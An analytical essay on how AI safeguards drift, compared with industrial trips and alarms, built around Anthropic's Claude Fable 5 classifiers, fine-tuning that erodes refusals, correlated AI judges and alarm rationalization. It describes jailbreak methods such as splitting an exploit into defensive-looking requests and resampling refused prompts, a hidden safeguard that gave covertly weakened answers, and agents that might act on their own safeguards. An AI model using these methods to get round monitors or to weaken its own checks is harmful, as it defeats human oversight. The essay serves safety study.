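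Hindsight makes the problem worse. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024), a paper on drift in healthcare, says people almost always identify early warning signs after a major accident. But investigators rarely know how often the same signs appeared when no accident followed. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* (2026) proposes using long-term medical records to find out how common a supposed deviation is in normal work. Without that information, investigators may mistake a routine adaptation for one person's error.

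Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies would also fit a company that was learning under difficult conditions. They reply that the cases are meant to show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure, and that organisations that haven't had a disaster don't release the records needed to study it. They also cite Sedlar and colleagues' review of 33 papers, which they say found consistent evidence of these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

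The review gives less support than this suggests. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and close variants, and excluded papers that didn't discuss either idea. A study of a company that kept to its standards would be unlikely to use these phrases, so the search would probably have missed it. Sedlar and colleagues also describe the literature as mostly conceptual, which is why they didn't formally assess its quality. They label 13 of the 33 papers as conceptual articles, including the only paper on nuclear power. Several others are case studies of accidents, which have the same selection problem as Barkett and colleagues' cases.

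Some papers in the review do offer evidence from ordinary work. In one rail study, researchers observed train driving and used interviews, focus groups and simulated scenarios with 28 participants. They reported that, over time, drivers had changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster. Such studies, like the inspections and surveys of plants and factories, answer the objection better than more disaster cases would, because they don't depend on an accident to reveal the drift.

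Even good evidence from those industries may not carry over to AI companies. Sedlar and colleagues left out sectors such as finance and retail because people's motives for deviating probably differ where there is no obvious physical danger. Most AI developers work in offices and don't risk injury if a filter fails, so in this respect they resemble workers in the excluded sectors. Less personal danger could make it easier to weaken a safeguard, but the review provides no evidence either way.

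AI companies also know far more about this kind of failure than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Many employ large safety teams, and some publicly warn about the risks of their own products. Barkett and colleagues respond that awareness isn't enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than verify. The Challenger case gives them some support, since NASA knew about the eroding seals for years and kept launching.

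## The view that AI safeguards are being corrected, not lost

When a company narrows a safety classifier, it may be repairing a fault. On this view, developers make a new safeguard deliberately strict, see which harmless requests it blocks, and narrow it as they get better at telling those requests from harmful ones. Engineers do much the same during commissioning, the trial period before new equipment goes into normal production. If an automatic shutdown is triggered by ordinary fluctuations in pressure, they adjust its limit or fit a better sensor. This would not count as erosion as long as the shutdown still acts in time when pressure rises dangerously.

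Both views predict that safeguards will narrow, but they differ on misses, the harmful requests that a classifier lets through. If developers are correcting a safeguard, false positives should fall while misses stay as rare as before, whereas erosion should make misses more common.

The public record of such changes is unusually detailed for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only vetted partners received. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative". The company expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become rarer as testing continued.

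### How a safety margin works

Soon after the model returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests. "Prohibited use" includes writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security professionals do but attackers also want, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. "Benign use" includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic intends to block the first two categories and allow benign use and much of the low-risk category.

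The classifier cannot judge every request perfectly, and some harmful requests look milder than they are. Anthropic therefore sets the limit for blocking short of the point where the high-risk category begins. It calls the band between the two the "safety margin", and it blocks requests in this band even though it thinks they are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

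A pressure trip has a margin for the same reason. The vessel in Goteti's example could withstand 5 bar, but its trip closed the valve at 3.75 bar. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a vessel will burst, but no instrument measures how much harm a request will lead to, so Anthropic has to judge both where the danger begins and how close each request comes to it.

The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A slightly disguised request may get past the limit, but it is likely to be one from the margin, which Anthropic blocked only as a precaution. An attacker who wants a working exploit needs a disguise good enough to cross the whole margin. A wider margin makes this harder but also blocks more harmless work. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

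### Launch, reversal and suspension in June

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model) visibly fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It blocked most biology and chemistry requests of any kind because it wanted to release the model quickly and had not yet built a more precise classifier. Production pressure led to an unusually broad safeguard in this case, although it would be expected to weaken safeguards.

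The announcement said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped harmful requests, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The average also hides who was most affected, since a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly while a novelist might never have seen one.

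Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model when the writer asked it "What is protein?" the day after launch. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. One question is little evidence about the classifier as a whole, but the change shows that someone was fixing obvious errors within days.

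Another safeguard gave users no sign that it was active. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier language models, it stayed in the conversation but gave deliberately weaker answers. Anthropic's safety document for the model, the *System Card* (2026), explains that the company didn't want to speed up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's original estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

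That estimate is easily confused with the figure of under 5%, which is the share of sessions with a fallback from any of the visible classifiers. The estimate is a smaller figure, given as a share of traffic, and covers only the hidden safeguard. That safeguard caused no fallbacks at launch, so the 5% would not have included it.

AI researchers objected fiercely to the secrecy, and Anthropic backed down the next day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's apology and its warning that users might now see more false positives. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a fuller explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. It said it could aim a hidden one more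 narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

This reversal matters to the correction view because correction depends on people noticing mistakes. A spurious trip is obvious to a plant's crew, but a researcher who got a weakened answer from Fable 5 would probably have blamed the model or the question, and could not have reported a false positive. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it accepted more false positives but gave users a way to find them. It also began to require 30-day retention of business customers' traffic on these models, partly to identify false positives.

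On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had discovered that certain prompts made Fable 5 point out vulnerabilities in software. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could use such a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Tom's Hardware reported that this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

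Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique had reached only into the safety margin. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

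The July classifier shows that safeguards can also become stricter, and that a company will sometimes accept more false alarms to achieve this. But Anthropic tightened it while under a government order and working to get its model back on the market. The argument for erosion already includes the exception that an independent authority can reverse the trend, so this episode doesn't count against it.

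### Narrower filters from August to October

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it blocks and permits, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

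The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called this both a loosening and "a rewrite, not a removal". Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic had blocked nearly all of biology because it couldn't yet separate the harmless part from the dangerous part, and much of the 85% came from releasing material it had never considered dangerous.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports the company's claim that new cybersecurity safeguards reduced false positives by 60%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so the improvement more than offset July's increase. They still trigger more often than the safeguards on Opus 5. Anthropic attributes this to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is more capable at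 cyberattacks. It did not change the biology safeguards.

By October, Anthropic was relying more on checking who was asking. *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page revised on 6 October 2026, describes three levels of access for verified security workers, with progressively fewer restrictions. It warns that classifiers may still block work that a customer's level permits while the company reduces false positives. Verification can spare approved customers many false alarms, so fewer complaints from them would not show that the classifier had become more accurate.

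### Three ways to cut false positives by 60%

A company can reduce false positives by building a better classifier, which is what the correction view assumes. It can also raise the existing classifier's blocking threshold, which uses up some of the safety margin, or narrow the classifier's scope so that it no longer blocks some kinds of request. Engineers at a plant can similarly fit a steadier sensor, raise the trip point from 3.75 to 3.9 bar, or decide that some operations don't need the trip.

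A hypothetical example shows how all three can produce the same headline. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 requests: 100 for exploits, 300 to search source code for vulnerabilities, and 600 for ordinary debugging. At first the company wants to block exploits and vulnerability searches, so only the blocked debugging requests are false positives.

| Change | Exploit requests blocked (of 100) | Searches blocked (of 300) | Debugging requests blocked (of 600) | Fall in false positives |
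|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 240 | 150 | n/a |
| Better classifier | 98 | 240 | 60 | 60% |
| Higher limit | 90 | 180 | 60 | 60% |
| Narrower scope | 98 | 6 | 150 | 60% |

With a better classifier or a higher limit, false positives fall from 150 to 60. The higher limit also lets through ten exploit requests instead of two, which readers could not tell from the headline figure. If the company narrows the scope instead, it has decided that searches are acceptable, so it now counts blocked searches as false positives too. By that standard, false positives fall from 390 to 156, which is again 60%, although the classifier is no better at recognising debugging.

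Fable 5.1 combined at least two of these changes. Anthropic narrowed the classifier's scope by letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocked searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software reaches its users. It reasoned that defenders usually have the source code of their own systems and attackers often don't. The classifier also blocked significantly fewer tasks than Fable 5's had on a sample of purely defensive coding traffic, which Anthropic had always meant to allow. The 60% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

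The decision about source code fits poorly with the events of June, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got it to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a classifier to prevent this, but two months after Fable 5 returned, it let any user of a more capable model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The decision can reasonably be defended on the grounds that weaker models could find the same flaws the researchers had found, so blocking Fable 5 had protected little. Anthropic had also permitted such searches on Opus 5 earlier, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, and in July Anthropic had still intended to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find.

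Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks could allow safeguards to drift, because it measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds. But if companies also use it to decide what to block, they will block less each time a competitor's model improves, even if the activity is as harmful as ever.

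### What would separate correction from loosening

Anthropic measured all the reductions itself. The August figure counts fallbacks, the September figure counts false positives, and the launch figure counts sessions, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

There is less evidence about misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate alongside the 85%. It published more on cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale on the company's own test of harmful requests. In another test, which gave an automated attacker 400 calls per task to get past the safeguards, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

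These results make a large increase in cyber misses unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a small one, because a classifier that catches everything in a test might still miss harder examples. The test of harmful requests also covers only what Anthropic still intends to block, so a search of source code that helps an attacker would no longer count as a miss.

Outside testers found a related weakness. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a complete exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one with the help of a weaker model. They split the job into parts that each looked defensive or educational, and the weaker model supplied the steps that turned the material into a weapon. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable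 5.1 added little, but the testers' method shows how a classifier can judge every single request correctly and still let a harmful project through.

The best evidence of correction would be an industrial-style proof test. A company would keep a fixed set of difficult harmful requests, test the classifier on it before and after every change, and publish the share missed. It would need to keep some of the requests secret from the people who train the classifier, and add new attacks without discarding the old results. Whenever it narrowed what the classifier was meant to catch, it would report the misses under both the old rules and the new ones. An outside body with access to both versions could then check whether the classifier had improved or the company had just redefined its errors.

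A longer record would also help distinguish correction from loss. Correction should slow as false positives become rare, and a company that kept narrowing its classifier after that point would be giving up protection. The Fable 5 record covers less than three months and begins with a filter that blocked a question about protein, so almost any change to its biology classifier was bound to look like an improvement. The categories Anthropic published in July are a firmer baseline for cybersecurity. If Anthropic moves more activities from the blocked list to the permitted one, its reasons for each move will be better evidence than the number of complaints it has prevented.

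## The view that learned safeguards fail in different ways

Comparing AI safeguards with industrial ones assumes that a model's refusals are similar enough to trips (automatic shutdowns) that past trip failures can help predict how refusals will fail. There is good reason to doubt this, because engineers build a trip to do one thing, whereas a model learns its refusals from examples. If the two fail differently, refusals might weaken without anyone bypassing them, and people who looked only for bypasses would miss this.

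### A refusal has no set point

Engineers can specify in one line what a pressure trip must do, such as close the valve at 3.75 bar, and anyone can check whether it does so, but nobody can write an equivalent line for a refusal. Developers instead train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to react to cues in the wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that some of these cues are harmless, which is why trained models also decline innocent requests.

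Plant operators who get too many spurious trips can raise the set point by a known amount and calculate how much margin they are giving up. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals has to retrain the model, which may unintentionally change its answers to other requests. Classifiers fall in between, because staff can move the threshold, but the score it applies to is learned.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, links the problem to how widely people use these models. Developers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is supposed to work properly. General-purpose AI models have no such limits, so they have too many possible uses for anyone to assess.

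Without a full specification, nobody can say exactly when a refusal has become too weak. A company could loosen its model's refusals a little with each version and never cross a written limit. An incomplete specification makes erosion harder to recognise, though not more likely.

### Why a refusal has no single failure rate

Khlaaf also applies the distinction between random and systematic failure to AI. She argues that methods designed for random hardware failure are unsuitable for AI systems, because a software fault produces the same error whenever the same conditions arise, until someone changes the design.

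Engineers can still calculate a failure rate for a learned system, but it means something different. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the probability of failure for a neural network that detects signs in images as the share of wrong responses to randomly chosen images. The network always responds to the same image in the same way, so the randomness comes from the choice of images, and a different set could give a different rate.

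Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they are carried out. One filter, a list of 174 text patterns, missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a set written by its own developers, who had added patterns whenever a case exposed a gap. It missed 52.9% in another set, which covered areas the patterns didn't target. Nobody was trying to defeat the filter in either test.

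This affects how much of the industrial calculation applies to AI. In a plant, the probability of failure depends on the share of time a trip is bypassed and on its failure rate when it is not bypassed. For an AI safeguard, that failure rate depends on who is sending requests and what they ask. The share of time on bypass is still meaningful, because a filter that is off for a customer blocks nothing that customer sends. Records of exemptions are therefore useful even where failure rates are not.

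Unlike a trip's parts, an unchanged model doesn't wear out, so delaying a test does not in itself make its refusals worse. However, a model that was hard to trick last year may be easy to trick once attackers have found new methods.

### What 1,000 successful tests show

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful prompts, chosen at random from the kinds of harmful request it expects, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003:

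(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the safeguard fails on less than about 0.3% of prompts. A trip with that failure rate would fall within SIL 2.

The result applies only to prompts chosen in the same way. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets a harmful answer. The test has a 99% chance of missing it, and ordinary users will hardly ever come across it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others to use. A larger test would lower the limit, but the developer would need about 300,000 refusals in a row to bring it down to one in 100,000.

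Attackers can also repeat a prompt, because a language model's output is usually partly random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the same 440 harmful requests five times. The results varied enough that relying on a single run could change a researcher's conclusion. If a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

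Attackers look for weaknesses in AI safeguards, so a small loss of protection can do far more harm than one would expect from a safeguard's average failure rate. An industrial trip doesn't face this problem unless someone sabotages the plant.

But frequent attacks make a safeguard's value easier to see. An industrial trip may go years without being needed, while a popular model receives harmful requests every day. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks. Companies can learn this quickly only when someone reports the weakness, and criminals have no reason to do so.

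### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident

Someone who bypasses a trip with a jumper wire normally knows what the trip is for, and an inspector can later find the wire. But a model can lose its refusals during routine work unrelated to safety. For example, companies often fine-tune models, training them further on examples of a particular job, such as answering medical questions.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models that had refused almost every harmful request in their tests. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests to as much as 85.7%. They chose the examples either at random or because they conflicted most or least with the model's safety training. All three selections did comparable damage, so screening out suspicious examples would not have prevented it.

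Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A company that checked only whether its model still did its job could easily overlook the much larger loss of safety, just as plant operators could miss dangerous pressure when a sensor reads too low.

Guo and colleagues then compared the models' internal signals before and after fine-tuning. The signal for refusal still built up as a harmful request passed through the model's layers, but the signal for compliance now built up earlier and became stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a standard refusal phrase cut harmful compliance by 50% without retraining.

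*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process sound, which could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. This is like an industrial safeguard whose sensor still works but whose valve no longer closes. Guo and colleagues think that refusals depend on a few directions inside a model, but Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeTune* that other researchers dispute explanations of this kind.

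### How often fine-tuning does this

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two general sets of questions and answers, repeating each run five times with different random starting conditions. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. For one model, it varied from 73% to 82% depending only on the starting conditions. When they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. This suggests most of the damage came from the new material rather than the training process itself.

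A later study by some of the same researchers had more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets, four of which had checkable answers. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training, then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, while one of the smaller models had become safer and the other less safe.

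They also found that some apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The two studies' main measures can also disagree. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model fulfilled a harmful request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful answers, and a model can fulfil a harmful request with an answer that is essentially harmless.

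Safety also varies among specialised medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several with the models they came from. One was consistently safer and three were less safe, while for another the effect depended on its size. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a training method meant to protect refusals, and reports that when models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, it preserved safety much better than the standard method. Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals, but a company can't know whether this has happened without testing its own copy.

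Many companies also use models that someone else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face listed as derived from just four small base models. An organisation that downloads one may not repeat the original safety training, or know whether whoever modified it tested its refusals.

Small losses are hard to tell from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. If researchers tested it with 1,000 prompts before fine-tuning and 1,000 after, they would see four bad answers in the first test and nine in the second. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model's rate had not changed.

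When a model is fine-tuned, someone chooses the data and starts the training, and there is usually a record of both. But the record describes a product improvement and doesn't mention a safeguard. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers counts operating with a failed instrument as a bypass. By that standard, a company that runs a model with weakened refusals has bypassed a safeguard, perhaps without knowing it.

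This strengthens the prediction that changes made for other reasons will disable safeguards without anyone noticing, at least for models that customers can fine-tune. It also makes the prediction about unrecorded overrides harder to test, because a company could record every deliberate override and still miss its largest loss of protection.

### When several layers share a weakness

AI companies often stack several safeguards, assuming that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much this protection depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

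Yang measured how often filters on agents' actions fail together. Some of these filters were AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it. Two judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. Both missed it in 5.2%, so when one judge missed an action, the other did too about half the time.

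Pairing a judge with the list of text patterns worked much better. The list alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, slightly more than either judge did, but the list and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent filters.

A filter's accuracy by itself was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. One set of extra patterns cut the pattern filter's misses by 20% but caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that some panels had let through.

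Yang could not establish why the judges' errors overlapped. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, and this explained between about a third and three-fifths of the overlap, depending on the method. The tests also did not include an attacker who adapted to the filters. An attacker who knew the text patterns could write a dangerous action that matched none of them, so the favourable result for the mixed pair might not hold against such an attacker.

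Evidence from other tasks suggests that language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, as did more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore add less than it appears to.

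The problem extends to building and checking software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that related models used to write, defend and test a program may share blind spots. A flaw that the first model introduces could then escape the other two.

Common-cause failure is harder to detect in AI than in an industrial plant, because two models from different companies share no wire or controller that an inspector could identify.

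Dependence also affects which bypasses do the most harm. In Yang's tests, removing one of the two judges would have doubled the share of dangerous actions missed, from 5.2% to 10.5%. Removing the text patterns from the mixed pair would have raised it about eightfold, from 1.3% to 10.5%. A company that wanted fewer false alarms might well remove the old text patterns and keep the more sophisticated judges. Companies that choose which layers to drop by comparing their individual accuracy could lose far more protection than they expect.

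### One change can reach every user

A bypass on one Gulf platform had no effect on the others, whereas a company that hosts an AI model can change a safeguard for all its customers at once, which makes repair much faster. When Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it did not have to persuade thousands of customers to install the new version.

Mistakes spread just as fast. Kroll and colleagues recall that faulty updates to a popular security program in 2024 stopped a large fraction of the world's computers, disrupting transport networks and financial markets. A faulty update to an AI filter could remove protection everywhere at once, and the failure would be less obvious than a crashed computer because the model would keep answering.

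Customers may not know which model they are using. Yang requested the latest version of one judge, but an older model handled 50 of the 112 batches of tests. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. Yang had not kept this field for earlier tests, so could not check whether the same thing had happened in them. Such substitutions make it harder to review updates as changes to a safeguard.

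Unlike erosion in industry, erosion in a hosted model should therefore come in steps, when the provider changes something, and affect many customers at once. A dated history of the provider's changes would be more useful than a survey of customers like the German insurers' survey of factories. But the provider's repairs don't reach copies that customers have downloaded and run themselves. As Seth and colleagues point out, whoever fine-tuned such a copy is usually best placed to measure and repair the loss.

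Unlike equipment protected by a conventional trip, a capable AI agent may itself act on the safeguards around it, so people would no longer be the only ones who could weaken them.

### Why the industrial record may still apply

Some of these differences are smaller than they seem, because modern trips contain software too. A programmable logic solver can have a design fault that no proof test of its sensor and valve would reveal. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that engineers use qualitative measures for software instead of calculating a failure rate, and choose those measures according to how much safety relies on the software. The lack of a fixed failure rate therefore doesn't rule out applying safety engineering to AI.

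Standards bodies have begun to extend these methods to AI. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. Conventional protection around an AI system is attractive if AI layers tend to share weaknesses, because it may not have the same ones.

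The two bodies are now developing the report into a series of specifications, TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a new project in May 2024. ISO/IEC says the part on guidance keeps the original report's scope and considers how security threats can affect safety. According to ISO/IEC's project record, the part on examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

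This work addresses machine learning directly, but it comes from a tradition concerned with equipment and fits a robot's emergency stop better than a chatbot's refusal to help write malware. Reviewers can check a robot's stopping distance against a requirement, but there is no such requirement for a refusal until someone specifies what the model must refuse.

Developers could do more to fill that gap. Kroll and colleagues say the traditional practice of writing requirements has been widely abandoned, and they blame the belief that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software engineering. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational domain for AI systems as well. A bank could do this for a model that only answers questions about accounts by listing the permitted topics and testing whether the model keeps to them. Defining a domain would be much harder for a general assistant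 that people use for everything from poetry to chemistry.

The best reply comes from Kroll and colleagues, who argue that organisational pressure affects the staff who manage a safeguard, whether the safeguard is a valve or a neural network.

This pressure can be a common cause of failure. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often some performance. They list unwillingness to accept this tax among the failure modes that different safety techniques may share. A company could remove two filters with unrelated technical errors at the same time if it decided that the tax on both was too high.

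However, this reply only shows that people will have similar reasons to weaken AI safeguards. It does little to explain unintended losses. A company under no commercial pressure could still damage its model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless examples.

### Which differences make erosion worse

The differences don't all count against the industrial comparison. Some would make erosion worse, some would limit it, and others would mainly hide it.

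| Effect on erosion | Difference from a hardwired trip | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Worsens it | Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals | Protection falls without a decision to reduce it |
| Worsens it | Attackers search for inputs that fail | A small weakness can cause disproportionate harm |
| Worsens it | A capable agent may act on its own safeguards | Controls on staff are no longer sufficient |
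| Eases it | Harmful requests arrive constantly | Companies have more chances to notice failures |
| Eases it | An unchanged model doesn't wear out | Late tests cost less than they do in a plant |
| Eases it | A provider can update every hosted copy | Repairs spread quickly, though so do mistakes |
| Hides it | A refusal has no complete specification | No clear limit shows when loosening has gone too far |
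| Hides it | The failure rate depends on the inputs | Good test results may say little about real attacks |
| Hides it | Related models share errors | Several layers may offer little more protection than one |

How safeguards are likely to fail depends on who controls the model. A provider that hosts its own model receives a steady stream of harmful requests, can keep a history of its changes, and can repair a classifier for every user. The main danger for such a provider is still a decision to loosen a safeguard, as in the industrial record. A small company that downloads and fine-tunes a model may have none of these advantages. The model's refusals are more likely to weaken by accident, and the nearest industrial precedent is the platform that went back into production without anyone knowing that its safety devices were still bypassed.

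## Whether false alarms lead to weaker safeguards or better ones

The first of the six predictions is that people will weaken safeguards that raise false alarms before they weaken any others. Process plants have struggled with false alarms for decades, and although some safeguards were neglected, engineers also found ways to reduce the false alarms.

False alarms led to both weaker and better safeguards at a chemical plant that Solvay opened in Pasadena, Texas, in 2015. Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers explain in *From alarm floods to highly protected status* that staff left the alarm horn disabled after commissioning because there were so many nuisance alarms. The horn also announced prompts during batch production, so operators lost useful signals too. They still had an on-screen list of alarms, but old alarms filled three or four pages of it, and the operators came to ignore it.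 Occasionally, utility equipment shut down unnoticed and production stopped.

### How false alarms weaken a safeguard

An alarm protects a plant only if an operator notices it, finds the cause, chooses an action, carries it out and checks that it worked. These steps take time. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield, a consultant on alarm systems, gives the example of a tank with three inlets and three outlets. If the level gets too high, the operator has at least 14 combinations of flows to consider, and might manage only a few such alarms an hour. Hollifield puts an acceptable load at about 150 alarms a day, or about one every ten minutes, and the most an operator can manage at about 300 a day.

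Operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced far more alarms than this before an explosion on 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, alarms had been coming in for five hours. Vaudrey and de Salis cite the official report's finding that in the last 10.7 minutes, an operator had to read, understand, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. That is one every 2.3 seconds, more than 100 times the highest rate that Hollifield considers manageable.

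Many of those alarms may have been accurate. A single failure can set off a series of alarms, as when a pump stops and the flow and pressure beyond it fall. Milford Haven is therefore evidence that operators can't use an alarm system that overloads them, whether or not the alarms are false. Nuisance alarms add to the overload by taking up attention before anything has gone wrong. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. After one incident there, investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

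Operators can't ignore a spurious trip as they can a false alarm, because a trip shuts down the process. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during restart among the effects of a spurious trip. Each one also adds a shutdown and a start-up, when accidents are more common. Operators who disable a trip that keeps firing may therefore believe they are making the plant safer, and they could be right until a real hazard requires the trip.

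### Reviewing every alarm

The usual remedy for too many alarms is alarm rationalization. Guidance for it comes from EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation first published in 2009. A company begins by writing down what deserves an alarm. A team of operators and engineers then reviews each alarm and records its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it.

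If a signal requires no action from the operator, it shouldn't be an alarm, and the team deletes it or moves it to a separate display. If there is too little time to respond, the team has to change the alarm's limit or find another form of protection. The team also ranks the alarms by importance, usually aiming for about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Most of the alarms at Pasadena had been labeled "critical" by default, so the label didn't help operators identify the most important ones.

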